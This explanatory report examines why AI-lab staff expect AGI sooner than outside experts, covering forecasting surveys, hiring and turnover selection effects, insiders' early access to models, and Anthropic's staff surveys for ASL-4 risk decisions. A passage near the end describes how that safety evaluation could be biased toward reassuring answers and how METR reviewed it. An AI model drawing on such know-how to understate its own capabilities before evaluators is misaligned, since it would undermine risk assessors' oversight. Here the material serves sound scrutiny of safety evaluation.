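Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely, though the public thought it slightly more likely than the AI professionals did. The AI professionals also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates for the slow scenario ranging from 16.5 to 60 percent.

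The first row combines the 27 people from industry with 25 who work on AI policy, but the industry average can have been at most about 31 percent (16.1 × 52 / 27), and only if every policy professional gave the rapid scenario no chance at all. If the policy professionals matched the economists' 14 percent, the industry average was about 18 percent. Either way, the 27 people from industry did not, as a group, expect AI to surpass humans at most tasks by 2030.

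The 27 respondents may not be typical of staff at the frontier labs, however. Karger and colleagues sent 454 invitations to staff at the companies behind leading models and 1,755 to staff at heavily funded AI companies, with some overlap. Only about one invitation in 80 produced a usable response, and the respondents may include few people from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, and engineers who think AGI is two years away may well have declined to spend that long on it.

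Two features of the questions could also have pulled the estimates down. Respondents saw the averages from an earlier panel, which had given the rapid scenario 22 percent, and may have stayed close to them. The rapid scenario also requires excellent robots. Someone who expects AI to do all remote work by 2029, which many people at the labs would call AGI, might reasonably choose the moderate scenario if they doubt that a robot will be able to fix a stranger's plumbing.

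The LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the same survey in February and early March 2026. Its 126 AI experts gave the rapid scenario a median of 23 percent, compared with 15 percent among the AI experts in the main survey. They gave the slow scenario 20 percent, so this group considered slow progress the least likely. Karger and colleagues suggest that the later date may explain part of the difference, though the two samples also contained different people. Most LEAP panelists also come from outside the AI labs. When the panel began, 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

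### The panel's median of 2050

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about AGI. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

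The experts' 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80 percent chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20 percent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance does not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians from separate questions.

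LEAP's strict definition also makes the forecast date later, since AGI is delayed if AI falls short in even one profession. A footnote in the Institute's summary gives a different standard, under which AI outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is harder to meet because AI must beat the best humans, but easier because it doesn't have to do so on every task. It is not entirely clear which standard the panelists had in mind.

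Changing the question seems to have moved the panel's forecast by about nine years. In February, its experts gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent by the end of 2030. About two months later, their answers implied a similar chance of AGI by 2039. The rapid scenario should be harder to reach, since it includes robots and requires AI to be as cheap as people, while the AGI question allows it to cost five times as much. But the rapid scenario only has to describe the world better than two alternatives do, while AI has to pass in every occupation to count as AGI.

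Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2050 and a lab leader's "two to three years", but not all of it. The rapid scenario resembles the "country of geniuses" that Amodei thought could arrive as early as 2026, yet LEAP's AI experts gave it less than a one in four chance by the end of 2030. Despite the panel's late date for AGI, its experts on average put a 35 percent chance on AI being at least as important as agriculture by 2040.

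In an older survey cited by Karger and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a similar median date, 2047, for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks.

### The lab leaders

The leaders of the labs no longer agree on when AGI will arrive. Wong (2026) compared their forecasts in *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, published in The Atlantic in February. Amodei and Musk had both said that AGI could be running by the end of 2026, while Hassabis thought it might take another decade. Altman had said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by" already. Less than two years earlier, according to The Atlantic, the chief executives had made fairly similar forecasts, for the late 2020s.

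These people see the most advanced models in the world, yet their answers ranged from dates already past to the mid-2030s. Private evidence evidently had not led them to agree. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions, as it does for LEAP.

Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from how executives talk about uncertainty. Suppose two of them see a 10 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2026, a 50 percent chance by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2040. If one tells a reporter that it could come this year and the other says it might take more than a decade, headlines will present them as disagreeing. Hassabis's dates may be an example. According to a Chinese report, his October 2026 estimate of two to three years replaced one of three to five, so "another decade" may have been the far end of a range.

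Vague wording makes lab leaders seem more confident than they are. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman's remark that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view". Neither this remark nor Amodei's "as early as 2026" gives a probability. Fortune also reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin.

### Vocal researchers and ordinary staff

Researchers who speak to the press are another poor guide to what a lab believes, because people who think the world is about to change have a strong reason to call a journalist. An engineer who is happy at work and expects AGI in 2045 has no such reason, and a journalist would have little use for the quote. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails". He suspected that other safety researchers had left because they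 held similar views, but he could not speak for all of them.

Ordinary staff probably hold a wider range of views than either the leaders or the researchers who speak out. The lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected a faster path than the academics did, and lab staff as a whole probably do too. But half of OpenAI's staff once bet that AGI would take more than 15 years, and a lab researcher in 2025 took it for granted that some colleagues were not believers. Lab employees seem to agree that AGI is worth discussing and planning for, but there is much less evidence that they agree on when it will arrive.

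Even less is known about employees outside research. Field and colleagues interviewed research scientists at the labs, and Karger and colleagues invited research and engineering staff, so neither study covers the people who sell subscriptions, negotiate leases or recruit. These employees are a growing share of the companies' staff. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, but about what its models can do rather than when AGI will arrive.

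### What a decent survey would need

A good survey would draw people at random from each lab's complete staff list, with enough from research, product and sales to compare those groups. Estimating the share of staff at a 3,000-person company who expect AGI by 2030, to within five percentage points, would require about 340 responses, and about as many from each of the other labs.

Getting 340 responses would be the hard part. If people responded at the same rate as the AI industry professionals in the survey by Karger and colleagues, it would take about 25,000 invitations, and OpenAI had just over 3,000 employees in mid-2025. A ten-minute questionnaire that managers let staff fill in at work would get a far higher response rate, but even a 50 percent rate would leave the result very uncertain. If 80 percent of those who answered expected AGI by 2030, the true share could be anywhere from 40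 to 90 percent, depending on what the other half thought.

An outside organization should run the survey, because employees may worry that a manager will see their answers. It could also use a coin toss to keep individual answers private. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin, but the organizers can still estimate the true share. If 70 percent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully. The true share is therefore about 20 / 50, or 40 percent. The method adds noise, so it needs a larger sample.

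The organizers should ask respondents for the probability of AGI by several fixed dates, without first showing them anyone else's forecast. They could randomly assign employees different definitions of AGI to measure how much of the disagreement is about the word. They should also ask respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. If 40 percent expect AGI by 2030 but most guess that 80 percent do, staff are less convinced than they sound, and the lab has the pluralistic ignorance described earlier.

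An outside panel should answer the same questions in the same weeks, because opinions can shift quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded at the start of July, covers seven big pieces of evidence from that year. The organizers should then survey the same employees every six months, including those who have quit. Otherwise, if a lab's average predicted date for AGI moved from 2032 to 2029, they could not tell whether people had changed their minds or the lab's staff had turned over.

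## Who joins and who leaves

Hiring and resignations alone could make the belief that AGI is near a majority view in a lab, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of AI researchers expect AGI soon, and that half of these believers join a frontier lab but only 5 percent of the doubters do. From a pool of 1,000 researchers, the lab gets 50 of the 100 believers and 45 of the 900 doubters, so believers make up about 53 percent of its recruits. The lab then stops hiring, and each year 20 percent of the remaining doubters and 10 percent of the remaining believers leave. After three years, about 36 believers and 23 doubters are left, and believers make up about 61 percent of the staff.

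The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds. The odds that a recruit is a believer equal the odds in the pool times the ratio of the two joining rates, here 1/9 × 10 = 10/9. Each year of departures multiplies the odds again by the ratio of the staying rates, 0.9/0.8. For hiring alone to produce a lab with 90 percent believers, they would have to be 81 times as likely as doubters to join. If 40 percent of researchers in the pool came to expect AGI soon, the original tenfold difference in joining rates would make 87 percent of recruits believers. The lab's staff would seem to have grown more convinced, even though the lab's appeal to each group had not changed.

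When a lab is growing quickly, departures matter less and the views of its staff depend mostly on who joins. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates by the data company Zeki that research and engineering headcount has grown by roughly 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. If the imaginary lab doubled in size every year and kept recruiting the same mix, believers would make up about 55 percent of staff after three years instead of 61 percent.

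### Why firms end up with people who agree

*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) presents an economic model of how a firm's employees come to think alike. The employees all want the firm's projects to succeed, but they start with different opinions about which course of action will work. They have no private information, so nobody treats a colleague's disagreement as evidence, and everyone acts on their own opinion.

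These assumptions give a manager a reason to hire people who agree with her. If she is 80 percent sure that training larger models is the way to AGI, and 20 percent sure that a rival method is, she sees an 80 percent chance that an applicant who shares her view will choose the right method, and a 20 percent chance for one who favors the rival. She may hire the first applicant even if the second is the better engineer, and sincerely believe that she is hiring for good judgment. Applicants reason the same way about employers, since few people want to spend years on a plan they expect to fail. As a result, beliefs within the firm become more uniform, even if nobody intends this.

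Shared experience then brings the employees' views closer together. The manager decides what the firm tries, and her staff all see the same results. If each larger model does better than the last, employees who began with different opinions move toward her view. They never see what a rival method would have achieved with the same money.

Employees of a lab may share a belief because the lab hired people who already held it, or because they learned together after joining. Their agreement is better evidence about AI if it came from learning, because employees who have watched a series of experiments have learned something about AI, even if the manager chose which experiments to run, while a lab learns nothing by only hiring people with the same opinion.

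In Van den Steen's model, shared beliefs are stronger among more important employees, in older and more successful firms, and under managers with strong beliefs. They can also survive turnover. If the same holds at the labs, senior researchers should agree about AGI more than accountants do. No survey has tested this, but the labs now employ enough people outside research for a comparison. *State of Talent Report* (SignalFire, 2026) found that recruiting and personnel, finance, and legal staff together made up nearly 17 percent of employees across six AI labs. Labs have little reason to ask these employees when they expect AGI.

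Under the model, a successful firm may also have a strong culture because it succeeded, rather than the other way round. ChatGPT's popularity could have brought OpenAI more applicants who believed in its plan and given existing staff a shared reason to believe in it. The strength of the belief afterward would then be poor evidence that the belief had produced ChatGPT.

### Why people overrate the work they choose

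Selection can also make a group too optimistic even when its members' original estimates were unbiased. Van den Steen (2004) explains in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that because people choose the option they think most likely to succeed, they are more likely to choose one they have overestimated than one they have underestimated.

A researcher might be choosing between three projects, each with a 50 percent chance of success. She doesn't know this, and her estimate for each project is equally likely to be 40 or 60 percent. Her estimates are right on average, but she picks the project with the highest one. Seven times out of eight, at least one estimate is 60 percent, so her estimate for the project she picks averages 57.5 percent, which is too optimistic even without any wishful thinking.

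*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four experiments with students and managers, and the results were consistent with this account. Participants were too optimistic about the options they chose, and did not seem to allow for the fact that they were more likely to choose options they overestimated. The account also implies that people overestimate an option before they choose it, whereas motivated reasoning would typically begin once they had something to defend.

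Career choices could also fill AGI labs with people who expect AGI soon. A researcher who can work on medical imaging, robotics or AGI is more likely to choose AGI if she thinks it will come soon than if she thinks it is a century away. If researchers as a whole are about right on when AGI will arrive, those who choose to work on it will expect it too early on average. If researchers as a whole expect it too late, those who join the labs could be about right, or could still expect it too late.

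Van den Steen's 2004 model also predicts that such people tend to credit success to their own choices, blame failure on outside events, and overestimate how precise their forecasts are. A researcher whose predicted date for AGI has passed might blame a shortage of chips and keep the rest of her forecast.

### An old gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues

The difference in outlook is older than today's frontier labs. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares published forecasts from before the current boom, sorted by the kind of work the forecasters did. For each one, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, worked out the first year in which the forecaster seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not. The medians for forecasts made since 2000 were:

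| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Other people | 2101 |

The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive 18 years earlier than the median researcher in other areas of AI did. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty. Nearly everyone working on AGI expected human-level AI within a working life or so, while some people in the rest of the field thought it would take far longer. This pattern would arise if people who expected it very late rarely chose to work on AGI.

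Differences in expertise would also put the three groups in the order that the table shows. AI Impacts suggested in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that AGI researchers might be close enough to the work to see what was coming, while other AI researchers would be partly informed and the public hardly at all. Another possibility was that AGI researchers, like most people, underestimated how long their own projects would take.

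The futurists' optimism is harder to explain by expertise. They were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers, though many of them knew the technology no better than other AI researchers did. Optimism more likely drew them to the subject than resulted from working on it. AI Impacts wrote in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that the bias from such selection appeared to be decades.

These data are too weak to show how large the bias is. The forecasts came from at least 12 different years, and people who predicted exciting dates may have been more likely to publish them. In a 2016 review of forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of a larger collection of individual predictions came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

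### Moves into, between and out of the labs

Some lab employees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often join the labs from universities. The stigma in academia around talk of an intelligence explosion may help push them out.

However, moving into industry is too common to be strong evidence of a person's beliefs. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70 percent of new AI doctorates go straight there. If 10 percent of all new AI doctorates were believers and they all took industry jobs, two thirds of the doubters would still have to join them to reach 70 percent. Believers would then be only 1.5 times as likely as doubters to go into industry. Selection as strong as in the tenfold example would have to happen when people choose a frontier lab over other companies, and nobody has published data on the beliefs behind that choice.

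*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people across frontier labs as small and dense. It traces nearly every important frontier model back to people who passed through OpenAI, which had itself recruited heavily from Google Brain. Because the labs have often employed the same people, their agreement that AGI is near is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

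Retention data show how many people move but not why. SignalFire (2025) calculated how many employees were still at each company after two years. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The table converts SignalFire's results into yearly leaving rates and adds Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures, which cover only research and advanced engineering roles.

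| Company | Still there after two years | Implied leaving rate per year | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The leaving rates of 10 and 20 percent in the opening example are thus realistic for whole companies, but there is no evidence that believers and doubters inside one company leave at such different rates. If a lab started with 53 percent believers, and each year 10 percent of believers and 20 percent of doubters left, it would keep 73 percent of its original staff after two years. It would keep the same share if just under 15 percent of each group left every year.

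Most of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026 went to other companies competing to build more powerful AI: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. SignalFire had earlier found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. Such moves can strengthen the belief that AGI is near at one lab and weaken it at another without changing it across the industry.

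Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and shares in rivals that had not yet gone public. None of these reasons is doubt about AGI, and the frustration suggests that some of those who left thought the race mattered. One former engineer added that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Those people may have joined as much for the way of working as because they believed AGI was near.

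Some people, including several who resigned over safety, also leave because they believe more strongly than their colleagues that AGI is near. If believers in the opening example left at 20 percent a year and doubters at 10 percent, believers would fall from 53 percent of the staff to 44 percent in three years. A long list of departures could therefore mean that a lab is losing its doubters or its most committed believers.

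### Telling selection from persuasion

Selection can account for much of the difference in belief between labs and universities, but it doesn't explain how people first came to believe that AGI is near, or show whether they are right. A student who read about OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, concluded that larger models would keep improving and applied to OpenAI was a believer before her first day. She had also responded to real, public evidence. If many of her colleagues joined for the same reason, selection would explain why the lab was full of believers, and their belief could still be well founded.

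According to Jared Kaplan, some people at Anthropic were skeptics when they joined and became convinced later. But people who now find the evidence overwhelming may misremember how doubtful they once were.

In *Formation of Beliefs About Markets*, Klein (2007) raises the same problem about politics when he asks whether living in Berkeley moves people to the left or attracts people who are already there politically. He cites a study by the economists Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky that came close to an experiment. Some squatters near Buenos Aires received legal title to their land while similar neighbors did not, because some of the original owners accepted the government's compensation and others went to court. The squatters who received titles later held more favorable views of the free market than those who did not. Neither group had chosen its position, so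 selection could hardly explain the difference.

A comparable study of the labs would survey doctoral students on when they expect AGI, first before they applied for jobs and then every six months, wherever they went. Suppose the median answer was 2033 among future lab employees and 2045 among the others, and two years later both medians were three years earlier. The whole 12-year gap would have existed before anyone joined a lab, and public news could explain the shift. If both groups had started at 2045 and only the lab employees had moved to 2033, something inside the labs would have changed their minds.

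Even the second result could have a hidden cause, since people who are about to change their minds may be the ones who apply. A lab could control for this by awarding a research fellowship by lottery among equally qualified applicants and surveying both winners and losers. If only the winners moved toward earlier dates, the lab could compare those who worked with unreleased models to those who only socialized with people who did.

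## What insiders see before the public does

In the autumn of 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, was working with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Alpöge's timeline, which ends with a proof on November 16. Alpöge announced the proof on Friday, November 20. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that he had messaged Amodei the previous Sunday night to ask about making it public. For four or five days, at least two people at Anthropic knew about a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, while Metaculus still forecast a solution around 2035.

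This is the strongest case for the private-evidence explanation. The insiders were right because of something they had seen, and no outsider could have become as confident just by thinking harder. An employee who knew and told friends that week that AI was much further along than they realized would have sounded like a zealot. If lab staff are often in this position, hiring, conformity and money may not be needed to explain their belief that AGI is near.

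### What the labs know

Lab staff use models that nobody else can. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and Claude raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. OpenAI's researchers also had early access to GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

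Insiders also see training curves, which show how a model's prediction error falls as it uses more data and computing power. The curves are usually smooth, so researchers can fit them to small models and extend them to a large one. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final error using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before a lab trains a model, insiders can therefore know roughly how well it will predict text, but what it will be able to do is much harder to know.

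Many of a lab's experiments fail without the public ever hearing about them. Anthropic described some of the failures behind its August result. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and Claude tried 650 ideas without success. After being told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found the improved bound.

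Private evidence can also be discouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes results from an internal set of small AI research projects. Opus 4 scored 0.355, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, and suspected that the instructions it gave the models suited the older one better. Someone who saw only the launch would have missed this result, which appears on page 115 of the system card.

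Many employees use AI in their own research all day, so they see where it fails as well as where it helps. One Anthropic researcher who tried early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that their work was now mainly managing several AI agents.

Long-serving staff also remember objections that turned out to be wrong. Until November 2026, skeptics could argue that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, argued that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ended this objection because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

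These memories are the weakest of the insiders' evidence. Most of the failed objections were public, so outsiders can remember them too. Failed objections also make better stories than those that still stand. Williams raises one that still stands, which is that AI might prove the hardest theorems yet struggle to plan a wedding, because skill in mathematics and programming may not carry over to messier work. Engineers who have watched many objections fail have some reason to discount the remaining ones, but those may have lasted because they are correct.

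### How long the lead lasts

The Riemann proof was secret for less than a week, but Alpöge, an Anthropic insider, had seen partial progress for longer. His timeline starts on October 6, six weeks before the proof, with a mathematical result that OpenAI had announced publicly. OpenAI's own staff had access to that result, but not to the work he did next.

Also on October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released hundreds of results from an "internal frontier model". Published counts range from 377 to 706. The company had used the same model for the Navier–Stokes work it announced in September, so its staff had the model by then at the latest. In October outsiders could read the results but still could not use the model.

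For an insider, it matters how much human help a result took. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude with expert knowledge for months. A proof from one prompt is good evidence of what the model can do for anyone. Alpöge's proof is harder to interpret because he wrote that he had steered the work to the right setting before Claude "began to leave me in awe", and a less gifted mathematician might never have got that far.

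In most product launches, lab insiders see a model a short time before the public does. Anthropic's researchers, for example, tried Sonnet 4.5 in the weeks before its release in September 2025. The known leads run from days to weeks, but some are minimum estimates because labs rarely disclose when they finished training a model.

Seeing a model weeks before the public does can help insiders predict the next few weeks much more than the next few months. When Anthropic announced its August result, it wrote that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The company had the unreleased model and the magazine did not, but neither hinted that a proof would come 14 weeks later. The proof used a different method,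 so Anthropic's statement about its techniques may still be correct, but the announcement did not say that anyone at the company expected Claude to succeed another way that year.

### What a lead is worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. In November 2026 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a lab's internal models are L months ahead of public ones on this trend, their horizons are 2^(L/3.6) times as long. The table shows the internal horizons for three possible leads, assuming the best public model has a horizon of 20 hours.

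| Lead | Internal horizon compared with public | Internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 63 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 200 hours |

An insider with a year's lead could give a model five weeks of work, while an outsider could give a model only two and a half days' worth. That difference would probably affect how the insider talked about AI.

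The effect on a forecast is much smaller. Suppose an insider and an outsider agree that AGI will arrive when horizons reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from 20 hours, the outsider counts 6.6 more doublings and expects AGI in 24 months. An insider with a six-month lead starts from 63 hours, counts five doublings and expects it in 18 months. Their forecasts differ by the six-month lead, and would differ by the same amount whatever threshold they agreed on. The outsider can remove the difference without inside information by assuming that the labs are six months ahead and subtracting six months.

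When progress is steady, insiders mostly see what everyone else will see a few months later. That lead is too short to explain a disagreement of decades. For a lead alone to account for the gap between the LEAP experts' median of 2050 and Hassabis's two to three years, Google DeepMind would need models about twenty years ahead of the ones it sells.

The length of the disagreement also counts against this explanation. When Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, he had seen models that the public had not. By the following autumn the public had seen models at least as good, and by the spring of 2026 LEAP's experts had seen several generations more. If the unreleased models of 2024 justified Amodei's dates, outsiders should have moved close to those dates once they had the same evidence. A gap remains, and LEAP's stricter definition explains only part of it.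 Much of the rest must come from people drawing different conclusions from the same evidence.

### When a short lead matters more

Defenders of the insiders can reply that the calculation assumes a smooth trend, and insiders know best when the trend is about to break. They may have seen an experiment that makes progress much faster, or learned which of ten promising research directions works. Outsiders can't correct for such knowledge by subtracting six months, because they don't know it exists.

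OpenAI's Q* project is a good example of what insiders can see early, and it bears on the question "What did Ilya see?" In November 2023, days after Altman's brief removal, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. The model could reportedly do only school-level mathematics. Reuters later linked the project to OpenAI's work on reasoning, and in September 2024 the company released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models then improved rapidly in mathematics and programming. Someone who understood Q* in 2023 had good reason to expect this progress about ten months before the public could try such a model.

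Modest evidence of this kind can also shift a person's median date by decades. Suppose either current methods keep working and AGI arrives in 2029, or they stall and it arrives in 2055. An outsider gives the first outcome a 45 percent chance, so her median date is 2055. An insider starts from the same estimate but then sees an experiment succeed. That success was one and a half times as likely if current methods will keep working as if they will stall, so his estimate rises to 55 percent and his median moves to 2029. Their medians are 26 years apart, although their probabilities differ by only ten percentage points.

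Medians can therefore make insiders and outsiders seem further apart than they are, and private evidence may explain more of the gap than the lead-time calculation suggests. That evidence would still have to be strong to explain the gap between LEAP and the most confident insiders. The panel's answers implied about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Moving from 20 to 80 percent means going from odds of 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favor, which takes evidence 16 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2039 as if it isn't. A model completing a year-long research project without help might be strong enough evidence. A promising training curve is too weak, because labs would probably see promising curves this year even if progress were going to stall in 2032.

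Strong evidence also tends to become public, and outsiders respond when it does. On betting markets, the chance that P versus NP, another famous problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 within about a week of the Riemann announcement, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction. If insiders believed AGI was near mainly because they knew about breakthroughs before the public did, their disagreements with outsiders should appear suddenly and end within a year or so. But the two groups have disagreed since DeepMind was founded in 2010, so the disagreement probably has other causes too.

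This could change if labs kept their best models for internal use, which many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected. Outsiders might then be years behind and would have to rely on what insiders told them.

### Insiders as witnesses

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The answers help determine which AI Safety Level (ASL), and so which safeguards, a model requires. For Opus 4, a few technical staff each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, took notes and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 describes the same procedure. By the time Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, models did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule much out, and the company relied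 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail.

| Model | Staff asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | Can it completely automate a junior machine learning researcher? | None said yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | The same | None said yes |
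| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools? | Five did not at first answer "unlikely"; after follow-up, 15 did and one gave no direct answer |

The first two results hardly support the idea that lab employees see AGI everywhere. Eleven times, a researcher at a company devoted to powerful AI reported that its new model could not do a junior colleague's job. These researchers could still expect AGI in three years, but if enthusiasm had overwhelmed their judgment, at least one would probably have said the model could do the job.

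These samples are tiny, however. At 95 percent confidence, even if the samples were random, up to 60 percent of Anthropic's researchers could have disagreed with the four asked about Opus 4, and up to 41 percent with the seven asked about Sonnet 4.5. The five dissenting answers about Opus 4.6 aren't clear evidence of a trend either, because Anthropic had changed the question from what the model could do now to what it might do within three months.

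Anthropic contacted the five employees and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of them had never directly said so. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from the updated review.

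METR also questioned what the survey could show even with a correct count. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each saw a 45 percent chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have given the same answers as fifteen people who thought it impossible. That difference matters for a company trying to show that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

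The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk, and METR noted that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think, from the summaries it received, that the pressure had been strong in this case.

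These possible biases would lead staff to understate what the model can do, whereas critics of the labs usually suspect them of exaggerating it to make sales. A high rating on a safety survey can bring expensive safeguards, which gives staff a reason to rate the model lower. An insider's account may therefore depend partly on whether the listener is an investor or a risk assessor.

METR also thought the question was too narrow. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously even though no model had fully replaced a researcher.

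Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Some of its reasons were private, including examples of the model's mistakes that Anthropic had shared. But it also relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's published evidence. Under the terms of the pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not ask for any redactions.

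### Feeling faster

METR doubted that the staff could judge AI's effect on their work at all, because of an experiment it had published in July 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

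Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they believed AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. The economists and machine learning experts whom METR consulted also overestimated AI's help, predicting savings of nearly 40 percent.

The experiment is a useful check on the Sonnet 4.5 survey, in which six of the seven researchers estimated their productivity gain. The estimates were 15, 20, 20, 30, 40 and about 100 percent, with a median of 25 percent. Someone who works 25 percent faster finishes the same task in 20 percent less time, which is the time METR's programmers believed they were saving while AI was slowing them down. If Anthropic's researchers misjudged their speed by the same factor, the median researcher was slower with Claude, and the one who reported a doubling was only about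 34 percent faster.

That correction is probably too harsh. Anthropic's researchers had newer models, knew the tools well and were often writing fresh code for experiments rather than changing a large program they had known for years. METR's later results also looked better for AI. In a second round that began in August 2025, programmers who returned from the first took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

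METR thought the second round probably understated the benefit, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study rather than risk having to do them without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most. In February 2026 METR announced it would redesign the experiment. The programmers' reluctance suggests that AI had become more useful to them, but it made the size of the gain harder to measure.

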